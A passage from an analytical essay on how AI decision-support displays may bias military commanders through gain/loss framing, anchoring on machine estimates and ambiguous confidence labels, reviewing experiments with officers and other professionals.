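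| 400 die | **0** | −69 | A |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The last row shows that a commander need not adopt the briefing's reference point. A commander who has accepted heavy casualties may choose the certain plan even when the briefing describes it as 400 deaths.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how much the wording can steer the choice. When the briefing describes lives saved, Plan B needs about a 42% chance of success to be as attractive as saving 200 soldiers for certain. When it describes lives lost, a chance of about 17% is enough, even though a plan with those odds saves only about 100 soldiers on average. Between 17% and 42%, the model predicts a choice of Plan B only if the briefing describes lives lost.

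David Mandel, a Canadian defence scientist, has questioned whether the usual experiment shows that people choose inconsistently. He found in 2014 that many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain programme look better than intended. Reading "400 will die" as "at least 400" makes it look worse. When he specified exact numbers, the framing effect disappeared. Other researchers dispute his interpretation. If he is right, people are responding to an ambiguity in the text, and ambiguous wording in a system's options could still steer them.

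### Wording experiments with officers and other professionals

The evidence on whether wording alone changes officers' choices is thin and conflicting. Military researchers have been interested in prospect theory for decades, and the central question is the title of a 2011 paper by Haerem, Kuvaas and colleagues, *Do military decision makers behave as predicted by prospect theory?*

Perrin and colleagues found no effect of gain or loss wording on US Navy officers, although their ship-defence simulation showed that the order of information affected them. One possible reason is that the officers were following a developing situation, so a single phrase was a small part of what they knew.

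Intelligence agents gave the opposite result on short written problems, including a version of the 600-lives choice. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the wording swayed the agents more than it swayed students, and the agents were more confident in their choices. Other college-educated adults fell between the two groups. The researchers had predicted this, on the theory that experienced people rely more on the gist of a problem. Here the wording changes the gist from some people certainly living to some people certainly dying.

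The result from intelligence agents is evidence against the idea that experience protects people from the effects of wording. But the agents weren't commanders, and a written problem leaves out what an officer would normally check. A summary table of casualties, though, is more like a written problem than like the Navy simulation.

Hayden and Thomas's study often comes up on this question, but they used "decision frame" to mean the setting of a decision (combat, finance or career) and did not test gain and loss wording. They sent questionnaires mainly to Army officers in California and received 297 replies. Officers chose the option labelled risky in 58% of combat answers, 31% of financial answers and 57% of career answers.

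Four of their five combat questions do resemble the rescue problem. In each, the two plans have the same average outcome in lives.

| Situation | Certain plan | Risky plan | Officers choosing the risky plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy attack will probably kill 100 men | 25 saved | 25% chance that all 100 are saved | 61% |
| Attack on a weaker enemy | 5 lost | 50% chance of losing 10 | 83% |
| The same attack, after the enemy proves stronger | 140 lost | 50% chance of losing 280 | 50% |
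| A company is pinned down by enemy fire | 40 lost | 40% chance of losing 100 | 43% |

Only the first question describes outcomes as lives saved. If wording were the main influence on officers' choices, they should have gambled least on that question. Instead, they gambled more on one of the other three and less on two. But the situations and numbers also varied, so the answers can't isolate the effect of wording. In the last situation, for example, the risky plan was an air strike very close to the officer's own position.

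Support for the gamble fell from 83% in the second question to 50% in the third, where the losses are 28 times as large. Under the 1992 value function, the larger losses multiply both plans' scores by the same amount, so the preference should not change. One explanation is that a company can absorb the loss of ten men, but most companies have fewer than 280. Yinling and Danmin (2008) also found that the number of lives at risk affected Chinese military undergraduates' willingness to gamble.

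Hayden and Thomas found that colonels and more senior officers chose the risky combat option more often than the most junior lieutenants did. Senior officers may learn to take risks, or the Army may promote people who already do. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way, results from cadets or students may understate how willing senior commanders are to take risks.

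Commanders also make these choices about other people's lives. Some earlier experiments suggested that deciding for someone else weakens loss aversion, perhaps because the decision feels less emotional. Mayiwar (2025) tested this in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* with 1,337 people in Norway: 271 financial advisers, 237 people at a local authority, 239 at a hospital, and 590 employees and leaders from various organisations. Most of those at the local authority and the hospital were leaders. Participants considered decisions about pensions, layoffs or pay negotiations, either for themselves or for a client or colleague.

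In all four experiments, people took more risk when the problem described outcomes as losses. Deciding for someone else made no consistent difference. Each participant answered both the gain and loss versions, in random order, so they could have noticed that the two were equivalent, but the shift still appeared. The choices were hypothetical, but this is stronger evidence about working professionals than any available about officers.

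An organisation may reward leaders for responding to wording. Mayiwar cites research in which people put more trust in decision-makers who were sensitive to framing, and considered them more effective leaders. A commander who treats "400 will die" and "200 will live" as interchangeable may be consistent but seem cold.

### When AI rewrites a military briefing

*Shaping Choices* (2025), a short paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, describes an experiment that combined gain or loss wording with text simplified by an AI tool. The researchers recruited 274 undergraduates at a university in the southern United States. Each student read one of two scenarios with a risk to civilians: a strike on an insurgent leader in an apartment building, or an operation to clear explosives from a village. Half of the students saw only the original military jargon,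 and half also received a plain-language version.

The description gave the operation either a 50% chance of success or a 50% chance of failure. Unlike the rescue problem, this one has no certain plan to compare with a gamble. Psychologists call this attribute framing, which means describing a single feature in positive or negative terms. It may be the more common form of framing on military displays, where software can report the same estimate as a 90% chance of success or a 10% chance of failure.

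Students who read about success rated military action as more desirable than those who read about failure did, with average ratings of 6.43 and 5.88. But the wording had no detectable effect on whether they chose to act.

That null result is weak evidence that wording doesn't affect the choice, because the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. The gap in desirability was about 0.31 standard deviations. If about half of the students favoured action, a similar shift in the choice would have changed the share choosing to act by roughly 12 percentage points. A standard power calculation gives an experiment of this size only about an even chance of detecting that difference. The study therefore suggests that wording can make an operation more appealing, but leaves open whether it changes the decision.

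The AI rewriting had a larger effect than the positive wording. Students who received the plain-language version rated action at 6.48, compared with 5.74 for those who saw only the jargon, but the two groups showed no detectable difference in how well they understood the scenario. If the result holds for officers, a tool that makes a briefing easier to read could also unintentionally make the proposed strike more attractive. However, the plain-language group read two texts instead of one, so repetition may explain some of the difference.

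The figures for mental workload are unreliable. The results section reports a higher workload for the plain-language group, but the discussion describes it as lower. The averages for the two text groups, 6.49 and 5.74, are almost identical to the desirability ratings, which suggests a copying error. They also contradict the averages for the two scenarios, 5.07 and 4.73. Both sets cover the same students, so the overall average would have to be both above 5.74 and below 5.07.

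The researchers, not the AI tool, decided which students read about success and which read about failure. In a working system, a language model may choose the wording itself, and its answers can change with the wording of its prompt.

### Being on the losing side

Some research on prospect theory and war compares people who are winning with people who are losing. A commander whose side is losing faces different facts from one whose side is winning, and may have good reason to accept more risk. The rescue problem, like a reworded briefing, changes only how the same facts are described.

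Roblyer (2009), in *When Do Their Casualties Count?*, ran two experiments in which American military officers and defence civilians decided whether to approve an attack that might kill foreign civilians. He varied the target's value, the estimated civilian casualties, and whether participants were told their forces were winning or losing. Support for the attack rose with the target's value and fell as expected casualties increased.

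The state of the war mattered only when the target was very valuable and the likely harm to civilians was high. In those cases, participants on the losing side were less sensitive to the harm and more likely to support the attack. Roblyer gives a real example of such a dilemma. In June 2007 American forces attacked a compound in Afghanistan to kill a senior al-Qaeda commander, and seven children died. Officials said the military had known children were there.

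Prospect theory can explain his result, because it predicts that people who see themselves as losing will take more risks. But a simpler account also fits. A commander might consider winning the war worth up to 10,000 civilian deaths. When victory is nearly assured, destroying a target might raise the chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, which would justify up to 10 deaths on that scale. When the war is going badly, destroying the same target might raise the chance by a full point, which would justify up to 100.

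If the strike would kill 40 civilians, this invented commander declines it while winning and approves it while losing. The commander places the same value on victory relative to civilian lives in both situations, and has neither loss aversion nor a curved value function. Whether winning or losing, the commander approves a strike expected to kill 5 civilians and declines one expected to kill 500. The state of the war therefore affects only the difficult cases, much as in Roblyer's experiments.

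Roblyer also examined six years of data from the second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. He compared the deadliness and location of Palestinian attacks in Israel with the civilian casualties of later Israeli operations, and found the same association between losses and tolerance of civilian harm throughout the period. The data are valuable because they reflect real decisions, but a deadly attack can also create a demand for retaliation or prompt operations in more crowded places. Either could raise civilian casualties without changing anyone's attitude to risk.

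Losses within a battle may have a similar effect. *Prospect Theory Goes to War*, a statistical analysis of twentieth-century battles, links losses to a greater readiness to keep fighting, up to a point where casualties clearly exceed what conventional theory could justify. How far a side's own position had changed since the fighting began mattered more than its position relative to the enemy. Commanders seem to have measured their losses from where they started, which fits the idea of a reference point.

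The Strategy Bridge's *Prospect Theory and the Problem of Strategy* (2017) connects this pattern with sunk costs, which are resources already spent that cannot be recovered. People may invest more in a failing effort because stopping would mean accepting the loss. The article applies the theory to the Athenian expedition to Sicily and to the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Nicias, who commanded the struggling Athenian army in Sicily, asked Athens either to recall it or to reinforce it heavily. The assembly sent a second force, and Athens lost both.

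Software could draw a commander's attention to such losses without changing any estimate. A briefing on whether to continue an assault might open with the 300 soldiers already lost or with the losses expected from another day of fighting. The first figure is accurate, but it should affect the decision only if it helps predict what will happen next. No experiment with officers has established how much the choice of opening would change their decisions.

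### Who sets the reference point?

In an experiment, the researcher writes the problem and so has some control over what participants regard as a gain or a loss. Political scientists who apply prospect theory to real crises have to work out how leaders saw the situation. The debate over their methods is relevant to any claim that a display made a commander see the situation as a loss.

In one of the best-known cases, President Jimmy Carter approved a dangerous mission in April 1980 to rescue American hostages in Iran. It failed, and eight servicemen died. Rose McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998) argues that Carter accepted the risk because he had already suffered heavy losses, with the hostages still captive and his political standing falling. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, preferred to keep negotiating and resigned over the mission.

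Winger (2017), in *Prospect Theory and Civil–Military Conflict*, uses prospect theory to explain why civilian officials and commanders can disagree about the same events. In August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers supervising the trimming of a tree in the Korean demilitarised zone. US commanders judged the incident by conditions on the peninsula, while Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, saw it as part of a global test of American resolve. Winger argues that these different reference points led them to weigh the risk of escalation differently and recommend different responses.

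He presents the case as a plausibility probe, a check on whether an explanation deserves further study. The case can't rule out the ordinary explanation that Kissinger and the commanders had different responsibilities and wanted different things. A general in Korea would have to fight any war that followed, while a secretary of state had to consider how allies and rivals elsewhere would react.

Jack Levy, another political scientist who helped bring the theory into the field, warned in the 1990s that it is hard to establish how a leader framed a decision. An analyst who infers the reference point from the choice can make the theory fit almost anything. If Kissinger had urged restraint, the same analyst could say that he was protecting a gain, America's existing standing in Asia. The argument becomes testable only if the analyst identifies the reference point from evidence independent of the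 choice, such as minutes written before the decision.

Prospect theory is also difficult to apply because foreign-policy outcomes usually have several dimensions, as Vis and Kuijpers (2018) discuss in *Prospect theory and foreign policy decision-making*. In the Korean crisis, these included the lives of soldiers, control of the zone and the credibility of American threats. If a leader is losing on one dimension and secure on another, the theory gives no clear prediction until someone decides which dimension counts.

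They also object that studies of foreign policy usually ignore probability weighting. A variation on the rescue shows why this matters. Suppose 30 people will certainly die under one plan, while another carries a 5% chance that 600 will die, also 30 on average. With the 1992 numbers, the certain loss scores about −45 and the gamble about −70. The model now predicts a choice of the certain plan even though the briefing describes losses, because it weights the 5% chance at more than twice its actual probability. If the briefing instead describes saving 30 people for certain or taking a 5% chance of saving 600, the prediction reverses again, with the gamble scoring 37 and the certain plan 20.

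Describing outcomes as losses tends to make people take more risks when the probabilities are moderate or large, but may not when they are small. Many military decisions involve a small chance of disaster, such as the chance that a limited strike starts a major war. A designer who wanted to push a commander toward such a strike could not rely on loss wording, because describing the unlikely war as a loss might make the commander more cautious.

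## Do machine-generated numbers anchor a commander's own estimates?

A planning display can give a commander figures for enemy strength, a plan's chance of success, expected casualties, likely civilian harm and the time left before a target moves. The commander usually has a rough idea of these already from patrol reports, maps and experience. Anchoring occurs when a number seen first shifts a later estimate toward it by more than the information it provides justifies. A commander should move some way toward a good estimate, so only the excess movement counts as anchoring.

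### How much movement is too much?

Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman proposed the anchoring index in 1995. To calculate it, researchers show one group of people a high number and another group a low one, then ask both to estimate the same quantity.

anchoring index = (typical estimate after the high anchor − typical estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the estimates, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

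Researchers who study advice follow one person at a time. The person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final answer.

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it completely.

In an invented example, a commander thinks there are 800 enemy troops in a valley, and the system says 1,200. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of an error, is 200 for the commander and 400 for the system. If the two errors are unrelated, the best combination weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation:

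weight on the system = (1 ÷ 400²) ÷ (1 ÷ 400² + 1 ÷ 200²) = 0.2

best estimate = 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 1,200 = 880

A commander who revises an estimate to 1,040 has given the system a weight of 0.6, three times what its accuracy justifies. If the system's standard deviation were about 163, a weight of 0.6 would be correct. Whether the revision is sound therefore depends on the system's accuracy, which the commander may not know and a confidence label may misstate.

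The commander and the system may also have used some of the same evidence, such as a satellite image, in which case their errors would tend to go in the same direction. If the errors in this example have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the system's estimate falls to zero, and the commander should stay at 800.

The anchoring index has a similar weakness. Suppose the system shows the number 1,200 to half of a group of such commanders and 400 to the other half.

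| Weight on the system | Estimate after 1,200 | Estimate after 400 | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 0.2 (justified) | 880 | 720 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 (too much) | 1,040 | 560 | 0.6 |

Commanders who update perfectly still have an anchoring index of 0.2. An index above zero proves bias only when the number they are shown carries no information, which is why the classic experiments picked numbers with wheels and dice.

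### Arbitrary numbers and experienced professionals

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants watched the wheel spin, so they had no reason to let its number influence their answers. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The estimates differed by 20 points and the wheel's numbers by 55, which gives an anchoring index of 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36.

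In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale tested anchoring among estate agents in Tucson, Arizona. The agents visited a house and read a thick packet of information about it, which was the same for everyone except for the asking price. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The agents' anchoring index was 0.41, compared with 0.48 for business students. Some of that movement may have been reasonable, since sellers know their own homes and an asking price is therefore some evidence of value.

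Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and roll a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. The participants said whether the sentence in months should be higher or lower than the total, then chose a sentence. They gave 5.28 months on average after a 3 and 7.81 after a 9, an anchoring index of 0.42. This is better evidence than the house prices that professional training doesn't remove anchoring, because the dice totals had no bearing on the case.

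The basic effect has replicated well. The Many Labs project (2014) repeated four anchoring questions, including one on the population of Chicago, in 36 samples and found large effects on all four. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls anchoring one of the most robust findings in research on human decisions. But the Many Labs questions tested general knowledge, and most participants had only a vague idea of the answers. The results don't establish how large the effect would be if the estate agent or dice experiments were repeated. An officer who has watched a valley for a week also knows far more about it than most students know about Chicago.

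Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring. In the first, people start from the number they have seen and adjust away from it, stopping as soon as they reach a plausible value. In the second, which Strack and Mussweiler developed, considering whether the number could be right brings supporting evidence to mind. A commander who sees "1,200" may remember a report of extra vehicles and forget one of empty barracks. That commander could give honest, specific reasons for the higher estimate without any sense of having copied a number.

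If a number affects which evidence people notice, it should have more influence when they see it before the evidence. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an anchor either before or after background information and then made an estimate. Anchoring was measured by dividing the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower figure means stronger anchoring. The figure averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when the background came first. The paper gives a standardised effect of 0.52, but its averages and standard deviations imply nearly 0.8, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result suggests that a system's estimate would influence an officer more if the display showed it before the reports behind it.

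Military writers often use "anchoring" more loosely. In *Human Biases and Errors*, a brief on AI decision support, the Indian colonel Kodilkar uses the 1944 Normandy landings as an example. The Allies reinforced the German high command's belief that the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais, and the Germans were slow to give up that belief. No number was involved, and the Germans had some reason to trust the large amount of false evidence the Allies supplied, so we can infer little from the example about how an officer would respond to a casualty estimate. Kodilkar himself says research on biases in military decisions is limited.

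### Estimates from a computer

In two of three laboratory studies that Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported in 2013, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. They had already seen a rating that a recommender system had supposedly predicted for them, and their own ratings moved toward it. The size of the shift depended on how reliable they thought the system was, so they seem to have treated the prediction as information, though it's hard to see what it could tell them about a programme they had just watched.

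Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) ask in *BIASeD*, a theoretical paper, whether AI systems could automatically identify the anchors that affect people. A system that could do this might warn a commander about an anchor or exploit it.

Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI*, tested the effect of a different kind of number, the best score available. They had 397 people search for the best combination of two dials, first alone and then with a simple AI helper that controlled one dial. Half of the participants could see the best score. When the helper joined, those participants tried about 6 fewer settings than they had alone, while the others tried about 19 fewer.

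Knowing the best achievable score may have kept participants searching, but those who saw it had also tried fewer settings when working alone, so they had less room to cut back. Seeing the score had no detectable effect on the gap between participants' solo scores and their scores with the AI. The score was also true and useful, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, so the experiment is better evidence of how a benchmark affects effort than of how an AI estimate distorts judgment.

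A medical study comes closer to the situation of a commander reading a system's estimate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working model, highly accurate on about half of the images but with substantial errors on the rest.

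Rosbach and colleagues then calculated how much the experts' first estimates and the AI's estimates each contributed to the final answers. Errors in the table are in percentage points.

| Condition | Weight on own estimate | Weight on AI estimate | Average error without AI | Average error with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| 10-second limit | 0.50 | 0.48 | 15.3 | 12.2 |

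Across both conditions, the weights were 0.55 and 0.44, which Rosbach and colleagues call a moderate anchoring effect. They also cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational for well-intentioned, independent advice, and that people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3. The experts became more accurate on average with the AI. A weight of 0.44 is therefore clear evidence that the experts used the AI's number, but it doesn't show that they relied on it too much.

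It may also overstate the AI's influence. No group judged the images twice without the AI, so nobody knows how much the experts would have changed their estimates anyway. An expert who ignored the AI but estimated more accurately the second time would tend to move closer to an accurate AI's estimate, and the calculation would count some of that movement as the AI's influence. This can't easily explain the whole effect, which was weaker but still present when the AI's estimate was worse than the expert's own. But the screen also showed which cells the AI had detected, along with example images, so some experts may have responded to that evidence rather than to the number.

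Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more experience relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by about 0.06 from each experience band to the next, across four bands running from under 5 years to over 15. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. The finding on experience is mildly encouraging for senior commanders, although pathologists see tumour cells constantly, while generals rarely get to compare an estimate of enemy strength with a count.

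The effect of time pressure is less settled. The reliance score rose from 0.48 without a countdown to 0.54 with one. Rosbach and colleagues mention an earlier study of AI-assisted predictions of student performance that also found stronger anchoring under time limits, and another of consumer price judgments that found no difference.

People don't clearly give a machine's number more weight than a human's. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts, saw advice and revised their answers. In a pooled calculation, they gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from what the study calls enterprise AI and 0.55 to advice from a human expert, with wide, overlapping margins of error. Averaging the individual weights reversed the order, with 0.38 for the enterprise AI and 0.44 for the human. The pooled calculation counts more heavily the rounds with a large gap between forecast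 and advice, while the average left out rounds with small gaps and cut off extreme values.

When participants saw enterprise AI and a personal AI together, they gave the two systems a combined weight of 0.65 and their own forecasts 0.35. This matters for a headquarters that runs several tools on the same data. In the invented valley, two systems with unrelated errors that both estimate 1,200 would justify an estimate of about 933. If both systems are repeating the same radar report, the second adds no information and the justified estimate is still 880. A commander can't tell which case applies from two matching numbers on a screen.

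### Where the machine's number comes from

The system's own estimate may also be anchored. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) adapted the dice experiment for Jev, an AI decision model. The prompt gave the total of two tossed dice and then described a shoplifting case, and the model chose a sentence of between 3 and 9 months. Its sentences differed in the same direction as those of the German legal professionals, though that alone doesn't show a large effect. The same model had answered nine trick questions correctly every time, even though each was asked 500 times, so a model that does well on reasoning puzzles can still be anchored.

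Results on whether language models anchor depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* reports a simulation with 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, anchor, question and data-cleaning rule, designed to show that reasonable choices can lead to different conclusions. One test of one model is therefore a poor guide to what a military system would do.

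If a system anchors on a figure in its prompt, it could return a commander's own assumption in a more authoritative form. For example, an analyst might ask a language model to estimate the enemy force in a valley and mention that headquarters expects about 1,500 troops. If the model's estimate shifted toward 1,500, the commander who supplied the original figure would see what looks like independent support for it.

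Kodilkar worries about anchoring during training. In his hypothetical case, a model learns from 100 examples that destroying a position takes 300 artillery rounds, then receives 100 more that suggest 500. He expects it to have trouble moving to the average of 400. But a model that predicts a single number by minimising squared error over all 200 examples will settle on 400, whatever their order. The problem is more plausible if engineers train a model on the old data and later make only small updates with the new.

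Replacing one model with another can also change the number. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension choices, two older OpenAI models chose from the same eleven products, and GPT-4 Turbo recommended more aggressive portfolios than GPT-4o. If military estimates vary between models in the same way, a routine software update could change the starting figure for every commander in a headquarters.

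### When a small shift crosses a limit

A small change in an estimate can have a large effect if a rule attaches consequences to a particular number. Suppose a commander may approve strikes expected to kill no more than 10 civilians and must send any others to a higher headquarters. The commander's own estimate for one strike is 12, and the system's is 6. With *w* as the weight on the system:

final estimate = 12 − 6 × *w*

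If a commander first estimates 12 deaths and the system estimates 6, giving the system's number a weight of 0.2 produces a revised estimate of 10.8, and the request goes to a higher commander. A weight of 0.4 produces 9.6, and the commander can approve the strike alone. A difference of 1.2 deaths therefore changes who decides. If the commander had started at 40 and the system at 20, a weight of 0.4 would have lowered the estimate by 8, to 32, and the request would still have gone to a higher commander.

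Anchoring therefore matters most when many estimates of expected harm fall near the limit. That may be common, because planners can change the munition, angle or timing of a strike until the expected harm is just below the limit.

One such limit applied during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to a New York Times report that July, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and all were approved. An estimate just under the limit would have let a strike proceed without Rumsfeld's approval, but it might not have changed whether the strike went ahead.

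The pathology experiment shows how a system can improve estimates on average and still cause mistakes at a threshold. Direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of 560 judgments, experts moved their estimates across the 25% line to agree with the AI, 29 times to the correct side and 38 times to the wrong side. The average error still fell because it counts every percentage point equally, whereas for the sequencing decision a move from 26% to 24% matters more than one from 80% to 60%. Some experts might have crossed the line on a second look without the AI.

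The time limit didn't affect how often the experts crossed to the wrong side, which happened 19 times with it and 19 times without. But their average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without.

Commanders can also have personal limits on civilian deaths where no rule sets one. For *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (2019), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel surveyed 234 American and Israeli officers about attacks on an enemy headquarters and a small air base. Among officers who named a maximum number of civilian deaths for the headquarters, the median was 50, and the middle half of the answers ran from 30 to 200. The later journal article, *Unreliable protection* (2020), concludes that officers understood the legal principle of proportionality but did not agree on how much harm it allows. Israeli officers tolerated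 fewer deaths than American ones, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

With limits this varied, the same shift in an estimate would change only some officers' decisions. Lowering the estimate for the headquarters from 60 deaths to 40 would bring it within the limit of every officer whose maximum was between those figures, but would make no difference to one whose maximum was 30 or 200. The system's number might also influence the limit. An officer with no firm view of how many deaths are acceptable could treat 40 as a guide to what is normal, and so end up with both a lower estimate of the harm and a higher tolerance for it.

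Statman and colleagues built an anchor into their survey by having some officers consider an attack that might kill 30 civilians before saying how much harm they would permit. The number came from the questionnaire rather than a machine, and the officers were judging acceptable harm rather than estimating expected harm. The studies of machine estimates described above did not test serving officers, so any figure for how far a system's number shifts a commander's estimate is extrapolated from another setting.

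Two of the same researchers have since proposed a method that could help fill this gap. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott, 2025) uses anchors to shift people's beliefs and then estimates how those beliefs affect decisions. In a military version, officers could read the same strike plan after seeing a high or low number they knew was random. They would then estimate civilian deaths and decide whether to approve the strike. If the number changed their estimates but not their approvals, anchoring would be a much smaller problem for commanders than the dice experiment suggests.

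## How do confidence labels affect the choice?

A confidence label is a word, colour or number that shows how sure a system is of an assessment or option. It can make one option look safer than another or suggest whether it is worth waiting for more information. It is easy to misread because "high confidence" has at least two meanings.

### Likelihood and confidence

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked over the text, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had in mind 65–35 in favour of an attack, while the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the sentence,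 what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

Kent proposed tying a few phrases to numbers, so that "probable" would mean about 75% and "almost certain" about 93%. US agencies now use a similar scale, set out in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Its seven bands include "likely" (55–80%) and "very likely" (80–95%). In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found that people understood scales better when researchers had built them from evidence about how people read the words.

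The directive distinguishes confidence from likelihood. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, while confidence describes the basis for that judgment, such as the quality of the sources. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

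A badge on a screen can easily merge the two. In an invented example, a system assesses two buildings:

| Building | Chance it is a command post | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | One intercepted call, plus the system's general knowledge of such buildings |
| B | 60% | Three weeks of drone footage and two informants |

The label "high confidence" would go to building A if it means "probably true", but to building B if it means "well supported". The difference affects what the commander should do next. An hour of drone footage could easily change the estimate for A, so waiting may be worthwhile, but another hour is unlikely to add much about B.

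*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) divides confidence further into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information could change the estimate. The study gave 223 officials at the US National War College scenarios in which the probability and each kind of confidence varied independently. Each kind had a distinct influence on how the officials judged the decision. Officers can apparently use these distinctions when someone spells them out, but a single confidence badge doesn't show them.

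A confidence label may have helped to stop a US strike on a Syrian reactor. According to his memoir, CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush in 2007 that the reactor, at al-Kibar, was certainly part of a weapons programme. But analysts had not found the programme's other parts, so Hayden could give that judgement only "low confidence". Bush replied that such a label made a pre-emptive strike very difficult to justify, and he decided against one. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that Bush also had time to wait, because analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material. Israel bombed the reactor later that year.

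A National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released in 2024, gives almost the same combination as an example of nonsense, a low-confidence judgment that a fictional country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour. If intelligence professionals disagree about whether this makes sense, a commander is unlikely to guess what a software designer meant by a green badge. The paper quotes an analyst who complained of trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales". In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using two scales, with percentages for the judgment and letters for confidence in the sources, but it later dropped them.

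### Words or numbers?

Many intelligence officials have worried that a number makes a guess look scientific and so encourages leaders to take risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, 208 at the National War College and 199 at Air University. Most were American officers at about the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel.

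The War College group read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to aid local forces. Each scenario came with optimistic, neutral or pessimistic estimates. The Air University group read only the neutral version of the hostage rescue. Friedman and colleagues randomly assigned officials to see the estimates as words ("likely") or as percentages (65%). The officials then rated their support for the action, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. Another 1,458 people took the War College version online.

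| Group | Scenario | Change in support when estimates were numbers |
|---|---|---|
| National War College | All | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| National War College | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.92 |
| Air University | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.81 |
| Online participants | All | −0.45 |

People were more cautious when they saw numbers, the opposite of what the officials had feared. At Air University, support for the rescue fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Both changes are about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. But the evidence from officials depends heavily on one version of one scenario, the neutral hostage rescue, which was the only one of the nine versions at the War College with a statistically significant change.

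The details of that scenario suggest a reason. It was "likely" that the hostages were at the compound, and "very likely" that soldiers could rescue them if so. In numbers, these were 65% and 80%:

chance of a successful rescue = 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52

The raid therefore had a roughly even chance of success, although both phrases sounded encouraging, and the officials were warned that a failed raid would almost certainly get the hostages killed. Those who saw percentages could work out the odds, and if they did, their caution was sensible.

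The two groups may also have understood the risks differently. Friedman and colleagues translated "unlikely" as 35%, but a review they cite found that people usually take it to mean 16%. Officials who saw numbers may therefore have considered a risk to civilians about twice as high as the one imagined by officials who saw words. The verbal version included a scale showing where each term fell, which should have narrowed the gap. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether numbers led officials to think more carefully or merely made them reluctant to act.

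A display that replaces "65%" with "likely" might raise support for a raid without changing the underlying estimate. Percentages have a drawback too, since a precise figure could anchor the commander's own estimate.

Numbers were more of a problem when officials had to produce them. In a second experiment, the War College group estimated how likely various statements about world affairs were to be true. Those who answered in percentages gave more extreme estimates than those who used phrases, and their average error score was 14% worse. There was no clear difference among the more accurate half of the officials. A staff officer who is poor at judging odds may therefore do more harm with a percentage than with a phrase.

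### When 90% means 70%

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. About 90% of the recommendations it labels 90% certain should prove correct. For example, if 100 recommendations to strike carry this label and only 70 prove correct, the commander gets 30 mistakes after expecting about 10.

If each correct strike is worth 1 point and each wrong one costs 4, a commander who approves all 100 expects a good result:

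expected: 90 × 1 − 10 × 4 = +50

actual: 70 × 1 − 30 × 4 = −50

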